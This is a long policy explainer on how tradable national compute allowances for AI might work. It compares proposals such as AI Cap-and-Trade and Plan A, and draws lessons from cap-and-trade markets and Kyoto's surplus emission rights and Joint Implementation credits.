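# Tradable compute allowances and the lesson of Kyoto's surplus emission rights

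## What a national compute allowance is and how trading one would work

A national compute allowance would be a country's right to use a set amount of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) over a set period, under a global limit agreed by governments. A country that could not use its full allowance might want to sell the rest, much as governments sold unused emission rights under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. No country holds such an allowance today. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on AI development in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. But President Trump has said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Claims about a market in compute allowances are therefore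 inferences from proposals, the way AI hardware works and some thirty years of pollution markets.

### Compute, and why anyone would limit it

Compute is the computing work or capacity used to train and run AI systems. In training, a model learns from data; inference is running the trained model to answer requests. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the capacity in chips or operations per second. The difference is roughly that between the electricity a power station generates in a year and the size of the station. An agreement could limit either one, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). A cap on chips would limit how much computing a country could do at any moment, while a cap on operations would limit its total over the whole period, whether it ran a few chips around the clock or many for a week.

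Both units are less uniform than a tonne of carbon dioxide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, by comparing their top speeds at a single kind of arithmetic. It cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the job.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the two other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published algorithm, and nobody can call the copies back. A chip is a physical object that only one user can compute on at a time, and whoever possesses it can cut a user off. Inspectors can count chips and read their specifications. The largest installations are also hard to hide, because they hold tens of thousands of chips in one place and draw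 dozens of megawatts. Compute also matters because developers found that more of it reliably brought better models, which is why the amount used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

Few firms make the hardware. ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is enough to make new production traceable, but they are less sure about existing chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, which leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions with no known owner. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts (around 10,000 H100s) but may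 miss smaller ones.

A cap on compute would also limit an input to AI rather than AI's abilities. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could still have discovered under caps of various sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, an allowance of fixed size would support more capable AI every year.

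By Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every owner, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An agreement that divided a cap equally among nations, or by population, would therefore probably give many countries far larger allowances than they could use at first.

### Cap-and-trade

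Cap-and-trade enforces a limit without specifying who makes the cuts. The American market in sulphur dioxide, the gas from coal plants that causes acid rain, is a standard example. *The design of environmental markets* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2017) describes how that market works.

1. Congress set a cap. The law of 1990 aimed to halve annual emissions from their 1980 level.
2. The government allotted allowances to power plants, free of charge and on the basis of what each had emitted in 1985–87, and issued fewer of them for later years.
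3. Continuous monitors measured what each plant put out.
4. A plant that emitted less than its allowances covered could sell the difference or bank it, which means keep it for a later year. A plant that emitted more had to buy.
5. A plant that came up short paid $2,000 for every uncovered ton.

Nearly every plant complied. Emissions fell 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, while coal-fired generation rose 25 per cent. Estimates of the cost saving range from 15 to 90 per cent when compared with various other policies that might have achieved the same reduction, though part of the saving came from the deregulation of railway freight rates rather than trading.

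The European Union's carbon market works similarly for power stations, heavy industry, aviation and shipping. One difference is that companies get their allowances mainly at auction rather than for free, according to the European Commission. Companies are fined €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of emissions they don't have an allowance for. The fine was about €121 per tonne for 2022, according to *Understanding the European Emissions Trading System*, a guide from Germany's emissions trading authority, DEHSt.

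A compute market would need all five parts. An international body would have to set the cap and divide it among countries, someone would have to measure what each country's chips were doing, and a country that used more compute than its allowances covered would have to face a severe penalty. Measuring compute use looks harder than measuring sulphur emissions was, since a power plant's chimney is in a known place and emits only a few relevant substances.

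Trade earns its place in the scheme by lowering the cost of meeting the cap. Experimental Economics Center's *Cap-and-Trade Applied to Water Pollution* (2006) uses two paper mills on a river. Left alone, Firm A would discharge 110 units of chemicals and Firm B 100. The government caps the total at 150 and gives each firm 75 permits, so both have to cut. Cutting a unit costs Firm A $10 and Firm B, with its older plant, $20. Any permit price between those two figures leaves both firms better off. At $15, a price picked here for illustration, the sums come out like this:

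| | No trade | Firm B buys 25 permits at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's cut | 35 units, costing $350 | 60 units, costing $600 |
| Firm B's cut | 25 units, costing $500 | none |
| Firm A's cost after permit sales | $350 | $225 |
| Firm B's cost after permit purchases | $500 | $375 |
| Cost of all cuts | $850 | $600 |
| Total discharge | 150 units | 150 units |

The river is as clean as before, and the two firms together save $250. A country that cut its compute use would give up the value of some training or inference, but the arithmetic is the same. If the last unit of compute is worth 10 to one country and 20 to another, and both are using their full allowances, a sale from the first to the second produces more value from the same total compute.

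A second attraction, in theory, is that allowances end up in the same hands after trade however the government first gave them out, as long as the costs of trading don't interfere too much. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that legislators can allot allowances to win political support without raising the cost of the scheme or harming its environmental result. By the same reasoning, giving poor countries a generous share of compute allowances would seem not to reduce efficiency.

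Trading depends on allowances being scarce. When regulators in southern California opened a market for two air pollutants in 1993 and 1994, they issued allowances for well more than actual emissions, and the excess lasted until 2000. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, allowances weren't scarce during those years, so there was nothing to give them a price.

### Surplus and hot air

In the river example, Firm A had to give something up for each permit it sold. If Firm A instead discharged only 40 units when left alone, it would still hold 75 permits and could sell 35 without changing its machinery. Those 35 would be a surplus, meaning the part of an allowance that the holder would not use even if it could not sell it. The 25 permits in the table were not a surplus, because Firm A would have used all 75 if it had no buyer.

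A country can come by a surplus legitimately, for example by retiring its least efficient data centres before the agreement began. A surplus is hot air if it exists because the allocation was generous, not because the holder cut its use. *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (Aldrich and Koerner, 2012) attributes the phrase to critics of Kyoto's market, who objected that the units on sale did not represent any reduction a country had made to meet its target. Most compute surpluses would probably be hot air, since a country that never had large data centres has no compute use to cut.

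### Selling a right, a service or a chip

A country with compute to spare could sell three different things, one of which is part of its allowance. That sale would transfer only a permission, by moving an entry from one national account to another. The seller would not need a data centre, and the buyer would still have to find chips.

Selling a service means renting out time on machines that stay where they are. Sastry and colleagues describe this as the more common way to use AI chips. Even OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The owner keeps control of the machines throughout and can refuse a customer or cut one off. A country that sells the chips themselves permanently gives up that control.

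American export policy shows why rules have to treat these transactions separately, since controlling the sale of chips did not by itself determine who could use them. The United States restricts which chips Chinese buyers may purchase. Chinese organisations could get round this by renting capacity in data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department has since added restrictions on that too, as TechRadar reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Separate guidance in 2026, aimed at sales to Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, did not require data centres already running the chips to stop, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

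Negotiators would have to decide which country's allowance covers the work when a laboratory in one country rents machines in another. If they counted it against the host country's allowance, a country with both data centres and spare allowance could sell the two together as cloud time. A country with no data centres could sell only its spare allowance, and this would most closely resemble the sale of surplus emission rights under Kyoto.

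### Governments and firms

In the sulphur market and the European carbon market, companies hold the allowances, and public authorities check their figures and collect fines. Most existing proposals for compute would also have companies do the trading. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving firms allowances for inference, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan for permits to build compute. When nations hold the allowances, no higher authority can fine them the way a regulator fines a power company.

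A government with a national limit can set obligations for its own companies and let them trade at home, according to *International Emissions Trading* by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). It can also let private traders into the international market. Under Kyoto, each government decided whether to allow this, and Sweden let anyone trade, according to the Swedish Energy Agency's *International emissions trading*. Aldrich and Koerner found that governments did most of the early trading and that brokers, banks and companies joined later. European governments could use Kyoto's national units to meet their national targets, but European companies could not use them to meet their obligations in the EU's own market.

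### Kyoto, and two questions for compute

The Kyoto Protocol came into force on 16 February 2005, after Russia ratified it (Woerdman, *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol*, 2005). Industrial countries, including the formerly communist states of eastern Europe, accepted targets for 2008–2012 that together came to 5 per cent below 1990 emissions, according to Offset Guide's *Offset Mechanisms under the Kyoto Protocol*. Each government received its target as assigned amount units (AAUs), each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and had to surrender enough units to cover its country's emissions over the five years. Article 17 let governments with spare units sell them to governments that were over their targets. Such trade was supposed to supplement action at home. To prevent overselling, each country had to keep a reserve equal to 90 per cent of its assigned amount or five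 times its latest reviewed annual emissions, whichever was lower. Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours received far more units than they needed to cover their emissions.

Kyoto's design relied on the fact that greenhouse gases mix evenly in the atmosphere and warm the planet by the same amount wherever they come from. It therefore makes no difference to the climate which country uses a given unit. With compute, it may matter a great deal. Negotiators might grant every country an allowance so that each had a fair share in building and using AI, but a country that sold its allowance would have money instead of that share. The buyer could put the extra compute into a frontier training run, the training of a model at or near the largest scale of its time, in a place where the seller has no inspectors and no way to shut the run down. It is unclear who would bear the risk if that model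 did harm beyond the buyer's borders.

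## What has been proposed so far for tradable compute permits

Three proposals from 2026 would let companies trade permits for AI compute. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* aims to save energy and help small companies. Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes charging developers for risk. *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. The proposals differ on the basic questions about a permit market.

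| | *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Christoph | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Inference | High-stakes training runs | Robots and compute in each country |
| Who holds permits | Large AI companies | AI developers | Companies, under a national cap |
| First allotment | Free, based on current computing | Auction | Governments agree on national caps |
| Who trades | Companies | Developers | Companies |
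| Who gets the money | Companies with permits to spare | Audit and safety work in countries that lack it | Citizens receive a dividend pegged to compute |

*Plan A* comes closest to a system of national allowances, because each country has its own cap.

### Free permits for inference

Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference, the computing that companies do to serve users. They think a cap on all computing would be too harsh and would hurt research. They estimate that OpenAI's inference takes about 10²⁷ operations a year and that a single leading training run is approaching the same figure, so the exemption for training is large. A company could also cut its inference, sell the allowances it saved and use the idle chips for training.

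A governing body would give allowances to every company that computes more than a set amount. They would be free, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move abroad to avoid paying. Each allowance covers an amount of electrical power, and a company's allotment for the year is

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

Here *O* is the amount of computing the company does and *B* is a benchmark for the power a unit of computing should need. *C* is an adjustment that could be 1 for everyone, or lower for a company that burns fossil fuels or broke the rules the year before.

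Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 1 unit of power per unit of computing, and *C* is 1. Both receive 100 allowances. The first company needs 0.8 units of power per unit of computing, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell or bank the other 20. The second needs 1.2, so it has to buy 20.

The formula does not cap total computing, since a company that computes more is entitled to more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect total computing to fall as the benchmark tightens, but the scheme would save power per operation without necessarily reducing the number of operations. If the benchmark and companies' actual power needs per operation both fall by 10 per cent, the smaller allotment still covers the same amount of computing.

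The paper also offers a proof that trade reduces computing. In its model, more computing lowers a company's error rate, with diminishing returns, and each unit costs a fixed amount *a*. In the simplest version, the company does √(1/*a*) units of computing without a permit market. If it can sell permits at a price *b*, it does √(1/(*a*+*b*)) units, because each unit uses up a permit it could have sold. If *a* is 0.01, the company does 10 units without the market and 5 at a permit price of 0.03.

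The proof takes the permit price as given, but the price depends on scarcity. Suppose ten identical companies each do 10 units of computing and have allowances for 10. At a price of 0.03, all ten would want to use 5 and sell 5, and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero and every company would go back to 10 units. Southern California's pollution market had the same problem. A stricter benchmark, such as the level the most efficient tenth of companies reach, would make allowances scarce and give them a price.

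Bornstein and Bedi hope that selling spare allowances will help academics and start-ups compete. But a university laboratory below the size threshold would receive no allowances to sell, and a small company would receive few because it does little computing. The biggest sellers might well be large companies with efficient data centres. According to the paper, Google has already cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

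### Auctioned permits for training runs

Christoph would have a regulator cap the total compute used for high-stakes training runs in each period, which Bornstein and Bedi do not cap. The regulator would decide which runs were high-stakes using the amount of compute and other signs of capability. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them afterwards.

The number of permits a run needed would be its units of compute times a multiplier for assessed risk. Independent evaluations would set each developer's multiplier, which would be lower for stronger safeguards. The amount of compute allowed under the cap would therefore vary with the evaluations. To take invented figures, 1,000 permits would cover 1,250 units of compute at a multiplier of 0.8 but only about 670 at 1.5. A regulator who wanted a firm limit on physical compute would have to change the number of permits whenever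 the multipliers changed.

Christoph thinks random audits and rising penalties could enforce the rules, since cloud providers already record use by the chip-hour. But he warns that developers might split a large job into pieces that each fall below the threshold. This would work less well against a cap on a country's total compute, because every piece would count towards the total.

Much of the world now depends on a few countries for chips and cloud services, and Christoph would respond by using auction revenue to fund auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. These countries would receive money rather than permits, so they could not wait for a better price or refuse a buyer, and their funding would rise and fall with the auction price. They would gain some ability to inspect AI systems but would still depend on others for computing.

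Christoph acknowledges that regulators in the European carbon market issued too many permits at first and that prices crashed. The regulators then tightened the cap, and he reports that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47 per cent, though he does not estimate how much of the fall the market caused. The European Union could tighten its own rules, whereas tightening a compute agreement between nations would require governments that had gained from a generous allotment to accept a smaller one.

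### National caps in *Plan A*

AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) and delay its development until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by someone who wrote a little of the plan, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The planners estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' customer records, but Epoch AI could match only about 78 per cent of frontier chips to an owner.

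Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, quotes the main terms of the permits, which cover robots as well as compute. Countries in the agreement limit growth in their robots and compute to a factor of four each year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. Companies want more of both, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

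At that price, permits for all 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, so it would matter a great deal who received them first. The reviewer thinks the plan's own assumptions imply an even higher price. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the plan projects growth of 50 per cent in 2032 and that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how quickly AI would spread and how much automated research would achieve.

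A limit that quadruples each year also allows a very large amount of compute. For comparison, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Tom Davidson warns that if the agreement collapsed, a large stock of compute would make any later race faster and more dangerous. Bayesian Investor, who quotes Davidson in a review, is less sure because he expects researchers to know more by then about making AI safe.

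The plan restricts growth partly to keep the United States and China in balance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows 150 per cent a year while China's grows 100 per cent. After ten years the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's, and the United States could easily overpower China.

Trade across borders could upset that balance. If American companies bought compute permits from Chinese companies, American capacity would rise above the level China had agreed to and Chinese capacity would fall, even though total compute stayed within the cap. A third country that sold permits to either power would also upset the balance by increasing that power's capacity. An agreement might therefore have to confine trade to companies within the same country, or require both powers to approve each sale abroad.

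Even without such trade, the caps would be difficult to divide. Bayesian Investor expects robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide them. A cap per head would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a cap based on existing robots. For compute, the United States would probably prefer a cap based on existing holdings, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute, while China would probably prefer a cap per head because it has more people. Negotiators might be able to trade a concession on robots for one on compute.

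They would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. He expects robots to divide American politics too, with Democrats wanting a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a high one to create wealth.

The caps might later have to cover ordinary computers. If the production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, someone might be able to gather enough of them for a secret training project. In that case, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan is to extend cap-and-trade to these chips, redesign them so that nobody can train AI on them, or both.

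A permit to own chips would still leave open what the owner could do with them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor compute but barely explains how they would decide which uses to allow. A company might pay for a permit and then find that the government had forbidden the work it wanted the chips for. Buyers would presumably pay less for permits with this risk.

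Countries other than the United States and China have a minor part in the plan. They follow the rules and in return receive data centres on their territory, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI generates. A saleable compute allowance is not among the listed benefits. Astral Codex Ten says this arrangement "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Hosting a data centre would give a country some physical control, which money would not, although the United States and China would still set the rules for using it.

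The plan also includes a citizens' dividend. Astral Codex Ten has it starting at $25,000 per person per year in 2033, while Bayesian Investor gives $45,000 for 2032. The dividend is pegged to compute, but Astral Codex Ten says rapid economic growth makes it affordable and does not mention income from permits.

Permits could become an important way to share AI's gains. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, nearly all income will go to the owners of physical capital, such as compute and robots, once AI can do all essential work. If governments used permits to limit the number of robots and chips, part of that income would go to the permit holders.

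### Limits without trade

Governments could limit compute without creating anything to trade. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would set a single ceiling on the compute anyone could use to develop an AI system. As with a speed limit, a country that stayed below the ceiling would have no unused share to sell, and nobody could pay to exceed it. Negotiators would not have to divide a total among countries. Poor countries would receive no income from the ceiling, though they would share in whatever safety it provided.

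The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set quotas by country for exports of computing hardware. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, likens the rule's three tiers of countries to first class, coach and no ticket. The top tier had almost unrestricted access. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule capped the compute that exporters could send to the middle tier. It also required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. Rhodium Group infers that Washington wanted to keep the training of large frontier models in America and in countries it trusted.

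These quotas restricted exporters and gave importing countries no right they could sell, so a middle-tier country that bought fewer chips than its quota permitted could not sell the remainder to a neighbour. The US government could also withdraw the quotas at any time, and it rescinded the rule in May 2025. Its more recent restrictions on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms target particular customers and do not set national totals. A government would have little reason to pay for an allowance that another government could cancel within months, so a market in national allowances would need a more durable agreement.

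Exchanges have also planned futures contracts for compute in 2026. A futures contract fixes the price of something for a later date, so a company that rents chips could use one to protect itself against rising rental prices. If governments capped compute, the contract would not replace the allowance the company would need to cover its work.

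## How Kyoto's post-Soviet surplus arose and where it went

Unlike the American chip quotas, the Kyoto Protocol gave governments national emission rights that lasted five years and that they could sell. Russia, Ukraine and their formerly communist neighbours received a surplus of these rights but sold only about a tenth of it, and most of the rest was never used to cover emissions.

### Allotments tied to 1990

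Kyoto's negotiators used one formula for every country with a target. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, give it as follows:

*assigned amount* = *base-year emissions* × *target as a fraction of base-year emissions* × *years in the period*

Ukraine promised only to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at or below their 1990 level. The National Ecological Centre of Ukraine's *Review of funds expenditure obtained under the international emissions trading in Ukraine* puts 1990 emissions at 934.1 million tonnes, which comes to 4.67 billion over five years. The official allotment was about 4.6 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*. The small difference probably comes from a different estimate of 1990 emissions. Ukraine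 emitted about 400 million tonnes a year over those five years, or 2 billion in total. This was 43 per cent of its allotment and left about 2.6 billion tonnes to spare.

The target was so loose because 1990 was an unusually favourable base year. Soviet industry was still running at a high level then, but after the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, the region's economies shrank and their emissions fell. Ukraine's emissions fell by as much as 60 per cent from the 1990 level and Russia's by about 40 per cent, according to *Too hot to handle?*, a report for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland, 2009). The formula made no adjustment for changes between 1990 and 2008, so Ukraine and Russia kept the right to emit at their 1990 level.

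Countries in transition from communism could also choose a base year other than 1990. Poland chose 1988, when it had emitted more. Eastern European countries accepted cuts of 5 to 8 per cent, but these were small compared with the falls in emissions that had already happened. In 2003–2007, before the Kyoto period began, Poland emitted only about 76 per cent of what its allotment would allow.

The same formula would probably produce the opposite error if applied to compute. Compute use has grown very quickly, so an allotment based on an earlier year would soon be too small for any country building data centres. A compute surplus is more likely to come from dividing the cap equally or by population, and governments would then know from the start which countries had allowances to spare.

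### A mistake or a bargain

Governments also knew about Kyoto's surplus early. According to Aldrich and Koerner, Russian officials and foreign negotiators widely understood that Russia would receive more units than it needed. Russian emissions were 39 per cent below the 1990 level when the country signed the treaty and still 36 per cent below when it ratified.

The size of the surplus was much harder to predict. *The Kyoto Protocol Carbon Bubble* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1998) estimated that Russia would have between 9 million and 900 million tonnes of carbon to spare over the five years, or 33 million to 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the unit Kyoto uses. The actual surplus was even larger, at about 5.7 billion tonnes, although the estimate covered only carbon dioxide from energy and the treaty covers other gases as well.

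Campaigners later called the surplus an error. Climate Action Network's *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010) attributes it to a wrong calculation of future emissions in Russia and eastern Europe. Aldrich and Koerner think instead that Russia agreed to ratify because of the 1990 base year. Both accounts have some merit, since negotiators could know they were giving Russia a surplus and still badly misjudge its size.

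The treaty could take effect only after ratification by countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, refused to ratify it. Russia had about 17 per cent, which left about 47 per cent for everyone else. The treaty therefore could not take effect without Russia, and the other governments were in a poor position to ask for a stricter Russian target.

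The American refusal also deprived Russia and Ukraine of their expected main customer. Russia therefore had great influence over whether the treaty took effect, but was much less likely to be able to sell the emission rights the treaty gave it.

### The size of the surplus

Published estimates of the total surplus range from 7 billion to 13 billion tonnes, mostly because people made them at different times. Climate Action Network gave 7 to 11 billion in December 2010, without explaining its method. In early 2012, Aldrich and Koerner found figures of 8 to 13 billion in earlier studies. All of these were forecasts, because the commitment period had not ended. The recession that began in 2008 made forecasting harder. Emissions in the European Union fell by 6.9 per cent between 2008 and 2009.

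Later researchers could compare the allotments with reported emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues put the surplus at 13 billion tonnes. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final data, available from the end of 2015. They found that the countries in the treaty emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined limit, or 12 billion over five years. They classed 2.2 billion a year of this as hot air, or 11 billion over the period, and attributed the rest to other causes. Part of the gap between 11 and 13 billion therefore comes from different definitions of the surplus.

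Russia and Ukraine together held nearly two thirds of the total. The table's figures come from Kollmuss and colleagues, and the shares of the 13 billion are calculated from them.

| | Surplus, in billions of units | Surplus as a share of the country's own allotment | Share of the 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5.7 | 34% | 44% |
| Ukraine | Just over 2.5 | 57% | About 20% |
| Poland | 0.64 | 24% | 5% |
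| All other countries | About 4 | Varies | About 31% |

Poland had the largest JI programme in the European Union, but its surplus was only a ninth of Russia's. The last row includes the rest of central Europe, where governments also had a considerable part of their allotments left. It also includes some western countries, such as Germany, which ended the period with spare units but had not expected a large surplus. Units that a western country had left over because its climate policies worked better than planned were not hot air.

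### Sales between governments

By 2014 governments had sold about 450 million AAUs, less than 4 per cent of the surplus. Details of individual sales are scarce because buyers and sellers usually negotiated in private and kept the price confidential. The UN's transaction log recorded transfers between countries but not prices, the names of account holders or contracts for later delivery. Researchers had to gather information about the market from news agencies and market analysts.

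Some of the prices became known. Poland sold AAUs to Ireland and the World Bank for €10 each in December 2008, according to a trader whom Aldrich and Koerner cite. Slovakia sold 15 million for €5.05 each to Interblue, a new company that resold them for €8 or more. An allowance in the European carbon market cost €15–20 at the time. Japan also bought AAUs, and Camco, a project developer based in Britain, bought some from Hungary to resell to a Japanese company.

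Ukraine's sales show how unreliable the records were. A UN-backed database listed 470 million AAUs sold worldwide as of September 2010, but the total dropped to 190 million when its compilers removed five Ukrainian deals. They had counted three of the deals twice. The Ukrainian government had cancelled the other two, contracts to sell 100 million units to the firm Dighton Carbon and 50 million to the firm Tawhaki International, because of worries about secrecy and resale.

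Sources differ on how many units Ukraine's completed sales covered. The National Ecological Centre of Ukraine counted 47 million units sold between 2009 and 2012, at about €10 each. The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade*, a Bloomberg report, puts sales since 2009 at more than 100 million.

Ukraine's register allows a rough check. According to Interfax-Ukraine, about 600 million units went to Ukrainian companies and to buyers under agreements with other countries. Ukraine issued about 503 million project credits, each of which used up one AAU. Subtracting these leaves roughly 100 million units, closer to the higher figure. But 600 million is a rounded number, and the remainder could include units that moved for some other reason. The higher figure might also include contracts that never went through, as the database did. The evidence supports only a range, from 47 million to a little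 over 100 million units, or 2 to 4 per cent of Ukraine's surplus.

Sales stayed low partly because European companies were barred from using AAUs, which closed the world's largest carbon market to sellers. Aldrich and Koerner thought that a government also risked its reputation if it was known to have met its target with hot air. *The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, an early analysis of the treaty's rules, had predicted that free-market models would be wrong because a unit had value only if the seller's government was willing to transfer it and the buyer's government to accept it.

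Sellers also held back, partly to protect the price. Eastern European governments indicated that they would sell at most 1.9 billion AAUs, and as of early 2012 Russia had sold none.

### Joint Implementation as a way into the European market

Surplus units could reach European companies under another name. Joint Implementation (JI) let companies in one country with a Kyoto target earn credits for projects that cut emissions, and sell the credits for use in another. It worked like this:

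1. A company proposed a project, such as capturing gas that an oil field would otherwise burn off, and estimated what emissions would have been without it.
2. An auditor, whom the company chose and paid, checked the estimate and later the savings that the company claimed.
3. The host government approved the project and, for each tonne supposedly saved, converted one of its AAUs into an emission reduction unit (ERU).
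4. The company sold the ERUs. A European power station or factory could then hand them in to cover its own emissions.

A host country could approve a project under its own rules or send it to a UN committee. Host countries issued 97 per cent of emission reduction units (ERUs) under their own rules.

The conversion in the third step was a safeguard. Kollmuss and colleagues illustrate it with a country that has 10,000 AAUs and would emit 12,000 tonnes if it did nothing, so it has to cut 2,000 tonnes. If it also converts 1,000 AAUs into ERUs for projects that don't reduce emissions, it has 9,000 AAUs left and has to cut 3,000 tonnes. The extra cut offsets the extra emissions of whoever bought the ERUs. The country's government therefore has good reason to refuse worthless projects, because it would have to make up for them with real cuts later.

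The safeguard fails when the country has a surplus. If the same country would emit only 6,000 tonnes, it could give up 1,000 of its 10,000 AAUs and still have 3,000 more than it needed. It would not have to cut emissions, while the buyer could emit 1,000 tonnes more. The host government would lose nothing by approving a worthless project unless it expected to need the spare units or sell them later.

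Companies had received almost 872 million emission reduction units (ERUs) under Joint Implementation (JI) by March 2015. Ukraine had issued 503 million and Russia 266 million by August 2014, about nine tenths of all ERUs issued by then. European companies had used more than 560 million ERUs in their carbon market by April 2015. Nearly twice as many units therefore left their home countries through JI as through direct sales of assigned amount units (AAUs).

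Russia and Ukraine issued many of these credits in a rush at the end. The Moscow Times' *Russia to Issue 100 Million Carbon Credits* (2012) reported that Vsevolod Gavrilov of Sberbank, the state-owned bank that administered Russia's projects, expected the country to issue about 100 million credits in 2012. He pointed to a Russian decree that limited the total to 300 million and added, "We are not interested in reducing prices." Russia issued 210 million ERUs that year and later removed the limit. Ukraine issued more than five times as many in 2012 as in 2011. Prices were already very low, but this mattered little to a government giving up AAUs it had no other use for.

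### How many of the credits were real

The environmental authorities of Austria, Finland and Switzerland commissioned Kollmuss and colleagues to study whether JI had reduced emissions. The researchers drew a random sample of 60 projects, chosen to reflect the mix of countries, project types and sizes, and assessed whether each was additional, meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. They looked at when each company had started work and at its arguments that the project was unprofitable, faced other obstacles or was unusual in its industry.

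They found the claim implausible for 43 per cent of the projects. These projects were mostly large and had received 73 per cent of the sample's credits. They found the claim questionable for projects that had received another 12 per cent of the credits. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective and based on limited public documents.

They also examined the six largest types of project, which accounted for 84 per cent of all ERUs. Only one type, the destruction of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, did well overall. A plant owner gains nothing from destroying the gas, so without a law or payment the owner would probably release it.

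The largest project type, preventing fires in Ukraine's heaps of coal waste, did badly. Companies there earned about a quarter of all ERUs for this work, which usually meant digging out the remaining coal. Almost all of these projects registered in 2012 but had begun at least four years earlier, which suggests they had not depended on income from credits. Their combined claims also implied that about 30 per cent of Ukraine's coal came from waste heaps, which the researchers considered highly unrealistic.

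Some Russian chemical plants may even have produced more waste gas in order to earn credits for destroying it. The credits were for burning HFC-23 and SF₆, two very powerful greenhouse gases. In 2011 the projects dropped safeguards that had limited their credits, and the plants' output of waste gas rose well above earlier levels. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) examine these plants in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*.

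Credit quality differed greatly between countries. The researchers had serious concerns about more than 80 per cent of the ERUs from Russia and Ukraine, but gave high ratings to 97 per cent of Germany's. A surplus removed a government's financial reason to check quality, which fits this pattern, but other pressures could still make it check. Poland also had a large surplus, yet 70 per cent of its credits came from projects that the researchers rated highly. Polish projects had to go beyond what European law already required, and Poland had rules against approving projects that were already running. Ukraine had written similar standards into its rules, but an official there told the researchers that his agency "did not make a big issue of additionality".

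The study is best known for the estimate that JI may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions. About three quarters of the 872 million credits probably represented no additional reduction, and about 95 per cent came from countries with a large expected surplus. Multiplying the total by these two shares gives about 620 million tonnes, which the researchers round to 600 million. The same calculation for the 560 million credits in the European market gives about 400 million tonnes.

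This estimate depends on two assumptions besides the judgements about individual projects. The first is that the surplus AAUs would otherwise have gone unused, which later events have supported. If Ukraine could have sold the same units ten years later, converting them in 2012 would have changed when the extra emissions happened but not how large they were. The second is that, without JI, the buyers would have made the cuts at home. A European company without ERUs might instead have bought credits from projects in developing countries, and some of those were also of doubtful quality. In that case JI's own contribution would be smaller than 600 million tonnes.

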